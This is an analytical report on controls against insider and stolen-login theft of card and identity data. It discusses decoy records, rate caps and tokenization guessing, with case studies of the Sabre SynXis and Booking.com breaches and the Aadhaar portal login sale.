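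*Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a dissertation from Purdue University, found that existing real-time tools could detect unusual use of tables and columns but missed increases in the amount of data retrieved. Such tools would miss an analyst who read 10,000 card numbers instead of the usual 40, because the column would be the same. Theft can also become part of the baseline for normal use if an employee was already stealing card numbers during the months the operator used to set it, or increased the number gradually.

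### Decoy records

A decoy record is a false entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Security specialists often call it a honeytoken, although it need not be the kind of token used with a vault. Symantec gives the example of a hospital that adds a bogus medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No doctor is treating that patient, so an employee who opens the record would have to explain why. Cossack Labs uses similar "poison records" in its encryption proxy to detect intruders who try to download a full database through an application.

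In a token vault, the decoy's token also has to appear among the genuine tokens in the merchant's order system. Otherwise a thief working through a stolen list would never submit it.

Suppose one in every thousand records is a decoy. A thief who took 6,000 records at random would have a 0.25% chance of avoiding every decoy (0.999^6,000). One who took 200 a day would have a better than even chance of hitting a decoy within four days. At 1,250 cards a second, the first alarm would come after about a second, but if the operator needed a minute to suspend the account, the thief would still get 75,000 cards. Decoys therefore work best when an alarm suspends the account automatically. Approved bulk jobs such as migrations would also set off the alarm, so the operator has to exempt them.

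*Behavioral Study of Users When Interacting with Active Honeytokens* found that software could generate decoys that users had difficulty distinguishing from real records. In a second experiment, telling users about the decoys in advance did not change their behaviour. This suggests that decoys are better at catching misuse than at deterring it. They are also much weaker against a thief who doesn't choose records at random, such as an employee who copies only the records of customers who have just called and so never opens a decoy.

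### Slow theft

The analyst who normally reveals 40 cards a day could steal another 25 without reaching the alert at 70. Over 250 working days, that is 6,250 cards, slightly more than the budget example allowed in three days. *Detection of Temporal Data Ex-Filtration Threats to Relational Databases* argues that ordinary anomaly detection misses insiders who combine the results of several queries, and that systems need to track users' actions over time. The operator could track the analyst's average over 20 days. If the days are independent, this average has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a rise from 40 to 65 would be obvious. Five extra cards a day could still go unnoticed for months, and would add up to 1,250 in a year.

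A theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase shows how slow collection can add up. The thieves took customer records rather than card numbers from a token vault, but they also relied on people with legitimate access. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that hackers bribed overseas support agents to share the records, which other criminals used to impersonate Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over cryptocurrency. Coinbase said more than 69,000 customers were affected.

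*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, which employed some of the agents. The complaint alleges that one employee photographed as many as 200 customer accounts a day and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. TaskUs rejects the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. If the figures are right, she used only a tenth of a 2,000-record daily budget on her busiest days. A budget of 50 would have limited her much more, but it would be practical only if agents normally opened fewer accounts than that. Blocking downloads would not have helped, since she allegedly photographed the screen.

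Coinbase said in a securities filing, quoted in Molly White's newsletter, that its monitoring had detected staff "accessing data without business need" in previous months. But the notice on file with the State of Maine dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, 136 days later. Both accounts can be true if Coinbase caught individual agents early but recognized the wider campaign only in May.

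Checking for business need catches this kind of theft better than checking volume. If the system compares each reveal with an open support case, even one unexplained reveal a day can raise an alert. An agent can still copy the record of a customer who really did ask for help, but can steal only the records that come up in the course of the job.

### When a cap blocks honest work

Hard caps can block legitimate work. During a wave of fraud, analysts may need to look up ten times their usual number of cards, and a cap that stops them could do more harm that day than a thief would. An attacker can also use up an account's allowance on purpose to lock out its owner. The danger is greatest when callers share a limit. Very Good Security counts requests for the vault as a whole, whichever credentials the caller uses, so one busy or hostile program could make every other program's requests fail.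 Separate caps confine the lockout to the stolen account, but an attacker with many stolen accounts can then take more data in total. An operator could give each account a hard cap and set a higher threshold for the whole vault that alerts staff without blocking anyone.

Queuing is the simplest way to handle peaks in requests. Basis Theory advises customers who exceed one of its limits to queue their requests and resend them more slowly. This works for nightly jobs, but usually not when a caller is waiting on the phone.

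The operator can approve a higher limit before a predictable peak. Basis Theory arranges temporary increases with the card networks for migrations that involve network tokens, the substitutes that card networks issue. Meta warns researchers as they approach their weekly budget, which gives them time to narrow a search or ask for more. An approval protects against theft only if the approver checks the reason and the thief cannot grant it with the same stolen login.

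For cases that can't wait, emergency access lets a named person exceed the cap for an hour, while the system immediately alerts others and records every detokenization. This right needs closer protection than ordinary accounts do. For example, a thief who stole the emergency export right that HashiCorp's *Transform Secrets Engine (API)* describes could read the whole vault.

### Guessing cards through tokenization

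Limits on detokenization do not cover tokenization requests, in which a caller submits a card number and receives a token. These requests never return a secret, but the response can confirm a guess.

This can happen when the vault always gives the same card the same token. Very Good Security offers this as an option called fingerprinting, described in its *Introduction*, and merchants find it useful for recognizing a returning card. But someone with a stolen list of tokens could submit possible card numbers and look for a match. One sample token in the PCI Security Standards Council's 2011 guidelines keeps the first six and last four digits of the PAN, which leaves only 100,000 possible numbers. A service that accepted 100 a second would process them all in under 17 minutes.

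The online bank bunq reports a related attack in its *Security bulletin*. Fraudsters sent large volumes of guessed card numbers and expiry dates through a merchant that used Mastercard's tokenization service. The merchant had too few controls against guessing, and the responses confirmed which combinations were valid. They then attempted small payments at merchants that required neither the security code on the card nor a second check by the bank. The fraudsters did not need to break into a vault or hold a detokenization right.

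Glazier (2020), in *Tales from the Front Lines*, found an even more open service while examining how a restaurant chain took online orders. Glazier works for Cequence Security, which sells protection against such abuse. The chain's outside card processor issued tokens without authentication or a rate limit. He submitted one card with 900 of the 1,000 possible security codes and received a token each time. This did not show which code was right, because the service issued tokens for wrong codes too. To find out, an attacker would have had to try the tokens at the checkout, which Glazier did not do. He recommends accepting only requests that belong to a valid order, and counting attempts so that a customer can make a few mistakes before having to log in again.

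Limiting attempts at each shop is not enough if the attacker uses many shops. Fortune (2016) reported on an academic paper in which bots spread guesses of a card's security code over hundreds of retailers and could find it in as little as six seconds. The limit has to apply to the card across all merchants, which only the card network or the issuing bank can do.

Rate limits can also block honest users. According to bunq, Mastercard cannot always impose routine limits because tokenization patterns are unpredictable, and bunq cannot add its own without blocking legitimate merchants. Instead, bunq monitors merchants for unusual requests. It describes disabling tokenization at certain merchants as the most effective short-term measure, although some customers then temporarily cannot set up recurring payments there. A cap on failed attempts might be less disruptive than a cap on all requests,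 because most guesses fail and most genuine customers enter their card details correctly.

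## Stolen logins at two hotel booking systems: Sabre and Booking.com

Thieves used stolen logins to read card numbers on the screens of two hotel booking systems, so they did not have to guess the numbers. One was SynXis, which the travel technology company Sabre runs for hotels. The other was the extranet, the website where hotels manage their Booking.com reservations.

### Why hotels can read guests' cards

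A guest who books a room online often gives a card number to the booking website, but the hotel charges the card. The hotel may take a deposit, collect payment for the stay, or charge a fee if the guest never arrives. Booking.com's help page *Accessing guests' credit card details* explains to hotels how to view a guest's card details and charge the card under the terms of the reservation.

SynXis connects business travel coordinators, travel agencies and booking websites to Sabre's hotel clients, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's *AG Grewal Announces NJ's Participation in $2.4 Million Settlement* (2020). More than 32,000 properties used it when Krebs on Security (2017) reported the breach. SynXis collected card details from all these bookings in one central system.

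The screen that shows a card is a reveal interface to that pool. A thief who can open the screen sees the full card number whether or not the system uses tokens internally.

Some charges do not require the hotel to view the guest's card details. Agoda's *How do I view the guest's credit card details?* explains that Agoda, another booking website, by default tries to charge any cancellation fee to the guest's card on the hotel's behalf. Once the hotel views the card, it has to collect the fee itself. Hotels therefore have a small reason not to view a card before they need it.

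### Seven months in SynXis

The SynXis breach began when an intruder obtained the login of one administrator-level account, according to *Sabre settles data breach with 27 states* (2020), a summary by the law firm Willkie. Sabre reported in a 2017 quarterly securities filing, and again in its annual report for 2019 (*Form 10-K*), that the intruder used the account to open a credit card summary page and saw card data first on 10 August 2016 and last on 9 March 2017. Sabre encrypted the cards, but "this credential had the right to see unencrypted card data".

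The intruder could read the cardholder's name, the PAN, the expiry date and, for some bookings, the card's security code. *Sabre Update on Cybersecurity Incident*, by the blogger Dissent (2017), reproduces a statement from Sabre that many guests had booked without giving a security code. Some bookings also used virtual card numbers instead of a consumer's own card number. Sabre found no forensic evidence that the intruder had removed data from the system, but could not rule it out. An intruder can copy a card number from a screen without leaving such evidence.

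The breach exposed about 1.3 million cards over the 211 days, an average of about 6,200 a day, or one every 14 seconds around the clock. The pace on active days was probably higher, because Willkie describes the intruder viewing cards on multiple occasions rather than continuously. Nobody could view cards that fast by opening bookings one at a time, so the intruder probably used a program or a page that listed many cards.

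A daily distinct-record budget would have reduced the loss, but the long period of access would have made it less effective. With a budget of 2,000 cards a day, the intruder could still have viewed 424,000 cards over the 212 calendar dates, about a third of the actual number. A budget of 100 a day would have limited the loss to 21,200. Sabre has not explained what the account was for, so it is unclear whether an administrator could have worked within that budget.

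Sabre said the account could access only a subset of reservations, and National Law Review's *Sabre Cyber Breach* reports that the intruder accessed less than 15% of bookings in the period. But because the system serves tens of thousands of hotels, 15% of its bookings is still a very large number of cards.

### Warnings and notices

Two security incidents should have alerted Sabre to the intruder, according to Willkie, but the company did not investigate until April 2017, when online travel agencies began reporting suspicious activity. The intruder had last viewed a card at least three weeks earlier, so the investigation came too late to shorten the theft. The intruder may have stopped voluntarily or lost access through a routine change, such as a new password.

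News of the breach then spread slowly. Sabre disclosed it in a securities filing on 2 May 2017 and told the card networks a day later. It told its hotel clients on 6 June, five weeks after the filing, although Willkie puts that gap at nearly two months. Sabre left it to the hotels to tell their guests, and the New Jersey Attorney General found that some guests heard nothing until 2018 while others received several notices about the same breach.

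In December 2020, Sabre agreed to pay 27 states a total of $2.4 million, or about $1.85 for each exposed card. Much of the settlement concerns the delays. The Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Resolves Data Breach Investigation of Sabre Hospitality Solutions* (2021) lists Sabre's main duties. Its future contracts with hotels must specify what each side will do after a breach, and Sabre must try to find out whether hotels have told their guests. It must also maintain a security programme, adopt a written incident response plan and submit to an outside assessment. Willkie adds that the assessor reports to Vermont's attorney general.

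### A second theft from the same system

In November 2017, Sabre noticed a pattern of activity in SynXis, concluded that someone had improperly obtained the logins of certain hotel users, and deactivated the accounts. Preferred Hotels & Resorts' *Security Notice* to guests dates the intruder's access from June 2016 to November 2017, so this theft partly overlapped with the first.

Alberta's privacy commissioner recorded Sabre's explanation to one affected organization in *P2018-ND-061* (Alberta OIPC, 2018). It was almost the same as the explanation for the first breach. Sabre had encrypted the card data, but the stolen credential "had the right to decrypt card data".

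The second theft was much smaller, affecting a fraction of 1% of the bookings in SynXis by Sabre's estimate, although the intruder had access for more than twice as long. This fits the idea that a hotel user's account exposes far fewer cards than an administrator's. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of bookings in a seven-month period and the second is a share of bookings in the system. The second intruder may also have looked at cards less often.

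A Sabre software release that December limited each hotel's access to card data to a single system, either SynXis or the hotel's own management software, according to Sabre's *FAQs for 9.11.2 Release* (2017). Sabre let each hotel choose how to handle its card data.

### Telephone calls to 40 hotels

Thieves targeting Booking.com posed as its employees on the telephone and persuaded staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates to give up their login details. Booking.com's security team traced the start of the incident to 19 December 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Decision to impose an administrative fine* (2020) blacks out the company's name, but the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA fines Booking.com for delay in reporting data breach* identifies it.

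The extranet required a username, a password and a two-factor code, and the callers asked for all three. Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only a stolen password, but it did not help when an employee also read out the code.

The accounts gave the callers access to the names, addresses, telephone numbers and booking details of 4,109 people. The callers also obtained the card details of 283 people, including 97 security codes. The Record's *Booking.com fined €475,000 for reporting data breach too late* quotes the company as saying that nobody had compromised the code or databases behind its platform. That is consistent with the regulator's account, since the callers used stolen logins.

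The thieves also used the booking details to try to get more cards. On 8 January 2019, someone posing as the hotel's reservations department emailed a guest. The sender claimed that the guest's card was not working and asked for a date of birth or another card, so that the hotel could charge 450 dirhams for the first night. The regulator concluded that the thieves had contacted many guests, possibly hundreds. Even a perfect limit on card views would not have prevented this, because the booking details alone were enough to make the request believable.

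### Four reports before an investigation

The hotel forwarded that email to its contact at Booking.com on 9 January and asked for an investigation. Company policy required staff to send any suspected incident to the security team immediately, but the contact did not do so. Booking.com later argued that the email had seemed unrelated to the extranet, which stores guests' email addresses in a scrambled form that hotels cannot read. The regulator replied that the email contained the guest's exact booking details, and that this should have been enough warning.

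The same hotel reported a second guest's complaint on 13 January and a third on 20 January. It had changed its logins after the first complaint, but changing a password does not protect booking details that a thief has already copied. Another hotel reported on 20 January that callers had approached several of its guests. The security team did not hear about the incidents until 31 January, and it completed its initial investigation on 4 February. Most of the delay therefore came before the security team looked at the reports.

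Booking.com told the affected guests on 4 February and the regulator on 7 February. European law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach once they are aware of it. The regulator held that Booking.com was aware by 13 January, so its report was 22 days late. Booking.com argued that it became aware only when the investigation ended, and that specialists can need weeks or months to connect scattered reports. The regulator agreed that investigations can take longer than 72 hours, but pointed out that a company may report what it knows and add the rest later.

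The regulator fined Booking.com €475,000, reduced from a basic amount of €525,000 because the company had warned guests and offered compensation. The fine was for late reporting, so the decision does not settle whether Booking.com had adequately protected the cards.

Booking.com also argued that the hotels were responsible for customer data they could see in the extranet. The regulator disagreed, because Booking.com decided how the extranet processed the data and controlled its security. Guests learned of the breach much sooner than in the Sabre case because Booking.com contacted them directly instead of leaving this to the hotels.

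The regulator later put Booking.com under closer supervision for a year from January 2023 because of late breach reports, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Booking.com was under tightened supervision for a year*. During that year, Booking.com reported several cases in which criminals had taken over hotels' accounts. Privacy-Web's *Booking.com meldt datalekken op tijd na ingrijpen AP* describes how the criminals asked guests to pay for rooms, for example by claiming that an earlier payment had failed. The requests looked authentic and came through Booking.com's own messaging system. Criminals who use this method do not need to reveal any stored card numbers.

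Booking.com also restricts some of the data it sends to hotels' other software. Guesty's *Troubleshooting* explains that missing phone numbers for Booking.com guests in Guesty's booking software are an intentional security measure. Hotels can still see the numbers in the extranet and in Booking.com's app, so the restriction does not stop a thief who has a hotel's login.

### Limits on viewing a card

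According to Booking.com's help page, a hotel can open each guest's card details up to three times, until 10 days after check-out or cancellation. The user must have administrator rights and enter the login name and password again. The security code disappears after one view. A user who logs in from a new device may have to wait five to seven days before seeing any card details.

Booking.com restricts new hotels further. Its developer page *Handling Payment related data* explains that they normally cannot view cards, except for guests who do not arrive and for cancelled non-refundable bookings. This applies until Booking.com has verified the hotel, or until the hotel has had enough completed stays and reviews and has paid its invoices consistently. The restriction makes it harder for a criminal to register a fake hotel and collect card numbers, but it does not affect someone who steals the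 login of an established hotel.

It is not known whether any of these limits applied in December 2018. The help pages that describe them are undated, and the Dutch decision explains how hotels logged in without mentioning a limit on card views. The thieves saw the cards of only 7% of the affected guests, and security codes for about a third of those cards. Limits could explain this, but some bookings could also have been made without a card or code, or the thieves could have found it easier to ask guests for their cards.

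Some of the limits would have made little difference even if they had applied. A limit of three views per card would not have prevented bulk theft, since a thief needs to see each card only once. Asking for the password again protects an unattended computer, but the callers already had the passwords. The delay for new devices looks more useful, because a thief would normally log in from a different computer. However, it would have helped only if somebody had noticed the strange login within the week, and the first hotel's report came three weeks after the incident began.

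Agoda adds a stronger check. After the user re-enters the username and password, Agoda sends a one-time passcode to a registered telephone number or email address, and the user must enter it to see the card. If each view requires a new passcode, a caller would have to persuade hotel staff to read one out for every card. A caller might manage this once but probably couldn't repeat it 283 times. The check is weaker if the thief also controls the email account that receives the passcode.

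The services also differ in how long a card stays available. Hostelworld deletes card details seven days after check-out, according to its *How long are customer's credit card details stored?* PynBooking, another booking system, allows two views of a card until five days after check-out. Agoda makes the card available only from seven days before check-in and clears the data after the third view. Deleting a card protects it against every kind of theft from that system, while hiding it from hotels protects it only against someone using the hotels' screens.

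These periods determine how many cards a thief can find on the first day:

viewable cards = bookings per day × days each card stays viewable

Suppose a hotel takes 30 bookings a day, and guests book 40 days ahead on average and stay for three nights. If the hotel can view each card from booking until 10 days after check-out, it can view 30 × (40 + 3 + 10), or 1,590 cards, at any time. If each card stayed viewable for two years, the total would be 21,900. Cutting the 10 days to five would remove only 150 cards from the 1,590. Opening access seven days before check-in, as Agoda does, would cut the 1,590 to 600, because 40 of the 53 days come before the guest arrives. Under any of these rules, a thief who stays logged in would still gain access to about 30 more cards a day.

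Booking.com's limits on viewing cards on its screens also do not control copies stored elsewhere. Booking.com can send card details directly to a hotel's booking software, but it sends the full details only the first time the software collects a reservation, unless the card later changes. Its page *Understanding the Payments API* describes a newer interface that also returns the guest's card when the hotel collects the payment. Myallocator connects hotels to booking websites, and its *Credit Card Details* lists 15 services whose card details it stores, including Booking.com, Expedia and Agoda. Users need a separate password to view them. A thief with that password might find cards from all 15 services without using up any of the three views on Booking.com.

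### What bounded each loss

| | SynXis, administrator account | SynXis, hotel users' accounts | Booking.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins | One | Several; number not published | Logins at 40 hotels |
| Period | 10 August 2016 to 9 March 2017 | June 2016 to November 2017 | From 19 December 2018; investigation completed 4 February 2019 |
| Loss | About 1.3 million cards | A fraction of 1% of bookings | 283 cards; booking details of 4,109 people |
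| How it came to light | Reports from online travel agencies | Activity that Sabre noticed | Guests' complaints, which hotels passed on |

The intruder with the SynXis administrator account obtained about 4,600 times as many cards as the callers who deceived the 40 hotels. The longer duration of the SynXis theft explains little of this difference. The first SynXis theft lasted 211 days, compared with 47 days between the start of the Booking.com incident and the end of the initial investigation. At their average pace over those 47 days, the callers would have collected only about 1,270 cards in 211 days.

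The larger theft needed only one account, so the number of accounts does not explain the difference in size either. The number of guests each account exposed probably matters much more. The 40 hotels' logins exposed about 103 guests per hotel. At that rate, the callers would have needed logins from more than 12,600 hotels to reach 1.3 million people, even if they had viewed every guest's card. Each new hotel also meant another telephone call and another chance for someone to become suspicious.

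The effect of account scope can't be isolated by comparing these incidents. The thieves were probably different people with different aims, and the callers may have wanted booking details more than stored cards. The systems also displayed cards differently, and one thief may have automated the work while the other did it by hand. The two SynXis thefts are a better comparison because they involved the same system, but the effect of scope is still uncertain there because the number of hotel users' accounts involved and how often the intruder used them are unknown.

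Assuming the thieves worked at a steady pace, the benefit of earlier detection is easier to estimate. If Sabre had cut off the administrator account after 30 days, the intruder would have seen about 185,000 cards and missed more than 1.1 million others. If Booking.com had locked all 40 hotels' accounts on the day of the first report, the callers would have seen about 126 cards instead of 283. Earlier detection would have protected far more cards at Sabre, where the intruder was viewing thousands a day through a single account.

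## Aadhaar: a purchased login to a national identity database

The hotel thieves had to steal each login or talk its owner into giving it up. In January 2018, a journalist in India bought a login to Aadhaar, the national identity database, from a stranger on WhatsApp, who created it for her on request. It let her look up the personal details of more than a billion people.

Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to the country's residents. UIDAI keeps names, addresses, dates of birth and phone numbers in a central database, along with fingerprints and iris scans. It issued the first number in September 2010 and had issued more than 1.19 billion by January 2018, according to UIDAI's *Circular No. 1 of 2018* (2018). Banks, phone companies, the tax office and welfare schemes use the number to check people's identities.

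### Twenty minutes on WhatsApp

Rachna Khaira of the Tribune newspaper published a timeline of how she bought the login. At 12:30 p.m., under the false name Anamika, she contacted a man who called himself Anil Kumar. He asked for a name, an email address, a mobile number and 500 rupees (about $8), and she created a new email address for the purpose. She paid at 12:48. A minute later, she learned by email that she was now an "Enrolment Agency Administrator for 'CSC SPV'", and at 12:50 she was in the portal. The Tribune's headline gave the time as 10 minutes, but by her timeline it took 20 minutes from the first message and two from the payment.

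The portal was a reveal interface that returned the person's name, address, postal code, photo, phone number and email address for any Aadhaar number Khaira entered. For another 300 rupees, a second man took remote control of her computer and installed software for printing Aadhaar cards. The software connected to a web address in the name of the Rajasthan state government, but she could not establish whether the site was genuine.

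Common Service Centres (CSCs) are local offices where private operators provide government services. The operators used to enrol people in Aadhaar but lost that work in November 2017. Khaira reported that for about six months sellers had been offering database access to more than 300,000 operators, and that more than 100,000 were suspected of having it. She did not explain the basis for the second figure, so it is best treated as a rough allegation.

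### Testing UIDAI's reply

UIDAI (2018) denied the story in a press note on 4 January, calling it misreporting and saying there had been no breach. It said that designated personnel and state officials had a search facility for helping residents with grievances, and that someone appeared to have misused it. The facility required an Aadhaar or enrolment number and gave limited access to "name and other details", but no access to biometric data. UIDAI said that complete logs made any misuse traceable and that it was filing a police complaint. It also argued that nobody could misuse the displayed details without biometrics, and that the Aadhaar number was not a secret.

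The first point describes how the access worked but does not contradict the story. The Tribune replied that an admission of misuse confirmed its account, The Quint reported. UIDAI's regional official had already told Khaira that only he and the director-general should have a login in Punjab, and that access by anyone else was a major national security breach. UIDAI's police complaint also accused her and the sellers of having "unauthorisedly accessed the Aadhaar ecosystem", according to The Wire's *Delhi Police Closes Case Against 'The Tribune'*.

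The dispute is partly about what counts as a "breach". UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, argued in ThePrint's *As SC extends Aadhaar-linking deadline, here's what UIDAI CEO had said* that leaking Aadhaar numbers would break the law but would not be a data breach, because people have to share the number. That argument doesn't cover the photos, addresses and phone numbers that the portal displayed.

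The portal showed no biometrics, as UIDAI said, and the Tribune had not claimed that it did. The Quint (2018) reports that UIDAI wrote to the newspaper to ask only whether its reporter could see fingerprints or iris scans, and said it would presume she could not if it received no answer by 8 January.

The weakest claim is that personal details are harmless without biometrics. This is true when an organization checks a fingerprint with UIDAI, but not when a clerk accepts a printed card. Khaira mentioned a man arrested in Jalandhar the month before for withdrawing money from someone else's account with a fake Aadhaar card. Personal details can also make a fraudulent request believable, as they did when callers targeted Booking.com's guests.

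UIDAI's statement that the Aadhaar number is not secret seems inconsistent with its own rules. Six months earlier, it had ordered organizations to store the numbers in encrypted vaults, and six days after the statement, it announced a way for people to avoid sharing them. Both positions can be right, because a person can safely give the number to a bank, while a list of millions of numbers still helps someone link records from different databases. But someone who bought a login could look up more people if the numbers were less secret.

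UIDAI apparently did not discover the sales from its logs, since the police complaint cited the Tribune's story as the source of the information. Logs help detect misuse only if someone examines them. In August, HuffPost India (2018) reported that police had traced the access to login credentials of the District Magistrate's office in Surat, Gujarat, and had questioned two workers at the Aadhaar centre there. Police sources said UIDAI had not shared details with them.

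Police closed the case in 2021. The Wire reports that they first concluded that an outsourced worker at the Surat office had shared the portal page with agents. After legal advice that sharing a link was not a crime, they decided there had been no illegal access. The tracing was slow, and although it reached an office, nobody stood trial. UIDAI's press note gave no figure for how many accounts had been used to misuse the facility or how many people's details had been viewed through them, although a complete log would contain both.

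### Accounts that could create accounts

According to The Quint's *Aadhaar's Dirty Secret Is Out*, any administrator of the portal could make another person an administrator by entering a name and an email address, so the seller did not need to break into anything to create Khaira's login. New administrators could add others in the same way, and no one at UIDAI had to approve the additions. The Quint relied on unnamed sources, but its description fits the email Khaira received.

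BuzzFeed News found the seller, Kumar, who said the name was a pseudonym. He had paid an anonymous member of a WhatsApp group 6,000 rupees for a login, with the promise that he could create as many more as he liked. He said he had sold access to seven people besides Khaira in the previous week. At 500 rupees each, those eight sales brought in 4,000 rupees, and four more would have recovered his costs. Any buyer who could also create logins could have become a competitor, which may help explain why he charged so much less than he had paid.

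Such delegation makes it almost impossible to say how many people hold reveal rights. UIDAI could list the officials it had appointed, about 5,000 according to a later news report, but each of them could add others, who could add more. If every account holder created eight accounts, as Kumar did, one account would grow to 73 after two rounds of sales and to more than 37,000 after five. UIDAI therefore could not use its list of appointed officials to rule out that 100,000 people had access, though this calculation does not show that they did.

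A complete list of accounts would not identify the people using them either. UIDAI's log might record that "Anamika_6677" had viewed a record, but Anamika was an invented name attached to an email address less than an hour old. To identify the user, an investigator would also need to know who had created the account, who had created that person's account, and so on back to someone whose identity UIDAI had checked.

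The police findings illustrate the difficulty. Khaira's email named CSC SPV, the company behind the service centres, but police traced the access to a government office in Surat. Someone with the Surat login may have created accounts under another agency's name, or the login may have been connected with the card-printing software rather than with her account. SabrangIndia's *Delhi Police close case against The Tribune for investigative reporting* reports that staff at the Surat office had shared the portal page with someone in Rajasthan, the state whose name appeared in the software's web address.

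Delegation also undermines distinct-record budgets, because a thief here could create extra accounts, each with its own budget, instead of having to steal them. If each account could look up 50 people a day, 100 accounts could look up 5,000. Suspending the original account would not help if the others kept working. An operator that needs delegation can make new accounts share their creator's budget and lose access when the creator does.

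Extra accounts would have helped an attacker most in guessing Aadhaar numbers. The Quint reported that an administrator could open another person's record by changing the 12-digit number in the page's web address, and warned that a program could collect everyone's data this way. The last digit of an Aadhaar number is a check on the others, so there are at most 100 billion valid numbers, and UIDAI had issued about one in every 84. At an assumed 50 attempts a second per account, an attacker with one account would find about 51,000 people a day but would need 63 years to try every number, while an attacker with a thousand accounts would need 23 days.

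### What UIDAI changed afterwards

The portal went offline within hours of the Tribune's report. On 9 January, Scroll.in, citing the Economic Times, reported that UIDAI had withdrawn access from all of its roughly 5,000 designated officials. An unnamed official told the newspaper that a search would now require the biometrics of the person whose details were being checked.

If UIDAI applied this as described, it was a much stronger control than a better password. A buyer could no longer look up a stranger, no matter how many accounts the seller created, because the stranger would have to be present to give a fingerprint or iris scan. The rule also serves as a check on the reason for each search, since a resident who wants help will usually cooperate. The official conceded that it might inconvenience people who wanted quick access to their details. Someone who cannot travel to an office is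 one example.

On 10 January, UIDAI announced virtual IDs, temporary 16-digit numbers that people can give to a bank or phone company instead of their Aadhaar numbers. Only the holder can generate a virtual ID, and each new one replaces the last. UIDAI can match it to the Aadhaar number, but the bank cannot work out one from the other.

The same circular introduced the UID token, a 72-character string that UIDAI returns to an organization after checking someone's identity. A bank always receives the same UID token for the same customer, so it can recognize her when she returns. A phone company receives a different one for her, so the two companies cannot use these tokens to combine their records. Under the plan, only organizations whose governing laws required the Aadhaar number could keep receiving and storing it, while others would have to use UID tokens.

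Pandey denied that virtual IDs were a response to the Tribune and called the new features "long overdue", according to The Quint's *'No Aadhaar Data Breach Ever,' Repeats UIDAI CEO on Twitter Q&A*. With virtual IDs, fewer organizations would hold Aadhaar numbers, so a thief with a portal login would have fewer lists to work from, but virtual IDs do not control who gets a login. UIDAI originally told organizations to finish the change to virtual IDs by 1 June 2018. UIDAI's *Circular No. 03 of 2019* (2019) records an extension to the end of March 2019 for most of them, and a request on behalf of banks that needed more time.

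### The Aadhaar Data Vault

UIDAI's rule on vaults predates the Tribune's investigation by more than five months. It applies to outside organizations that store Aadhaar numbers, such as banks and phone companies, but not to UIDAI's own records, which Khaira searched with her login.

The 25 July circular from UIDAI (2017) requires these organizations to use tokenization. A bank must move every Aadhaar number, and any connected data such as the identity file it received from UIDAI, into a single store called the Aadhaar Data Vault. Its other systems may keep only a token, which UIDAI calls a reference key.

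The vault must be encrypted, with its keys stored in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device). It must also be kept in an isolated part of the network that only internal systems can reach. Staff may view the numbers only through applications that authenticate each user and log their actions. The vault must raise alerts for unusual or unauthorized access attempts. An organization that ignores the rule risks penalties under the Aadhaar Act and its contract with UIDAI.

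UIDAI at first did little to check whether organizations followed the vault procedures. CAG's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by India's national auditor, found that UIDAI relied on audit reports from the organizations and had not independently verified compliance. In 2018–19, outside auditors examined 106 of the 204 organizations that requested identity checks, and UIDAI examined eight.

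UIDAI's *Circular No. 14 of 2025*, dated 4 November, replaced the 2017 rule and an interim circular from July 2025. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co, the July circular had already introduced the narrower scope, the three hosting options and the encryption standard. The table therefore compares the November rules with those of 2017.

| | July 2017 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a vault | Organizations that check identities with UIDAI, and other entities that store Aadhaar numbers under the Aadhaar Act | Organizations that check identities with UIDAI and store the numbers |
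| Where it may run | An isolated network zone, with no list of permitted hosts | The organization's or its technical provider's premises, an approved government cloud, or a vault service |
| Encryption | Required, but no algorithm named | AES-256 or stronger, or as UIDAI's latest technical specification requires |
| Reference keys | Must not allow recovery of the number; random identifiers suggested | Same test, and hashes of Aadhaar numbers prohibited |
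| Names, addresses and photos outside the vault | Allowed if the Aadhaar number is not stored there | Allowed on the same condition, but encrypted |
| Vaults run for several organizations | No specific rule | Complete logical separation, and yearly audits of the cloud infrastructure |

According to Khaitan & Co, UIDAI's earlier guidance extended the vault requirement even to companies that only kept employees' Aadhaar numbers in digital form. The 2025 rules exempt such companies if they do not send the numbers to UIDAI for verification. Organizations that are still covered may store only what UIDAI returns after an identity check, not the number a customer typed in to request it.

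The ban on hashes guards against an attack that recovers Aadhaar numbers by guessing. A hash is a scrambled value that a computer can calculate from a number but cannot directly reverse. However, there are only 100 billion possible Aadhaar numbers, so someone could hash every one and look for matches. If the organization had used a fast, unkeyed hash, this would take less than two minutes at a billion attempts a second. Random reference keys do not have this weakness.

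A large bank may run a vault for smaller firms that check identities through it, but UIDAI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Aadhaar Data vault (ADV)* (2025) states that the bank cannot access those firms' data. Neither circular limits how many Aadhaar numbers an authorized account may read. The 2017 circular called for alerts on "unusual and/or unauthorized" attempts, whereas the 2025 circular mentions only unauthorized access. If an authorized employee suddenly read 10,000 numbers, that would be unusual but arguably not unauthorized, so the 2017 wording covered this case more clearly.

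### Would the vault rule have stopped the sale?

Most of the vault's technical protections would have made no difference to the portal. Encryption and hardware-protected keys do not stop a search by someone with a valid login. Reference keys would not have helped either, because the search facility existed to return a person's details from their Aadhaar number. The vault rule mainly protects that number, which Khaira had to supply herself. It allowed organizations to keep details like those she received, such as names and photos, outside the vault.

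Allowing logins only from internal systems would probably have blocked her, since she used her own computer and a new account. It would have been less effective against staff in Surat, where police believed someone had used the Aadhaar centre's server to look people up. Critics quoted by Global Voices (2018) said UIDAI had used a similar restriction on an earlier tool for viewing Aadhaar holders' details, whose logins worked only from approved internet addresses. They had warned in 2017 about giving state officials such access.

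The requirement to log access would have added little, because UIDAI already kept logs. Alerts could have helped if they had covered new accounts as well as searches. A few searches by a new administrator look like ordinary help for residents, but one administrator adding eight others with unverified email addresses in a week should stand out.

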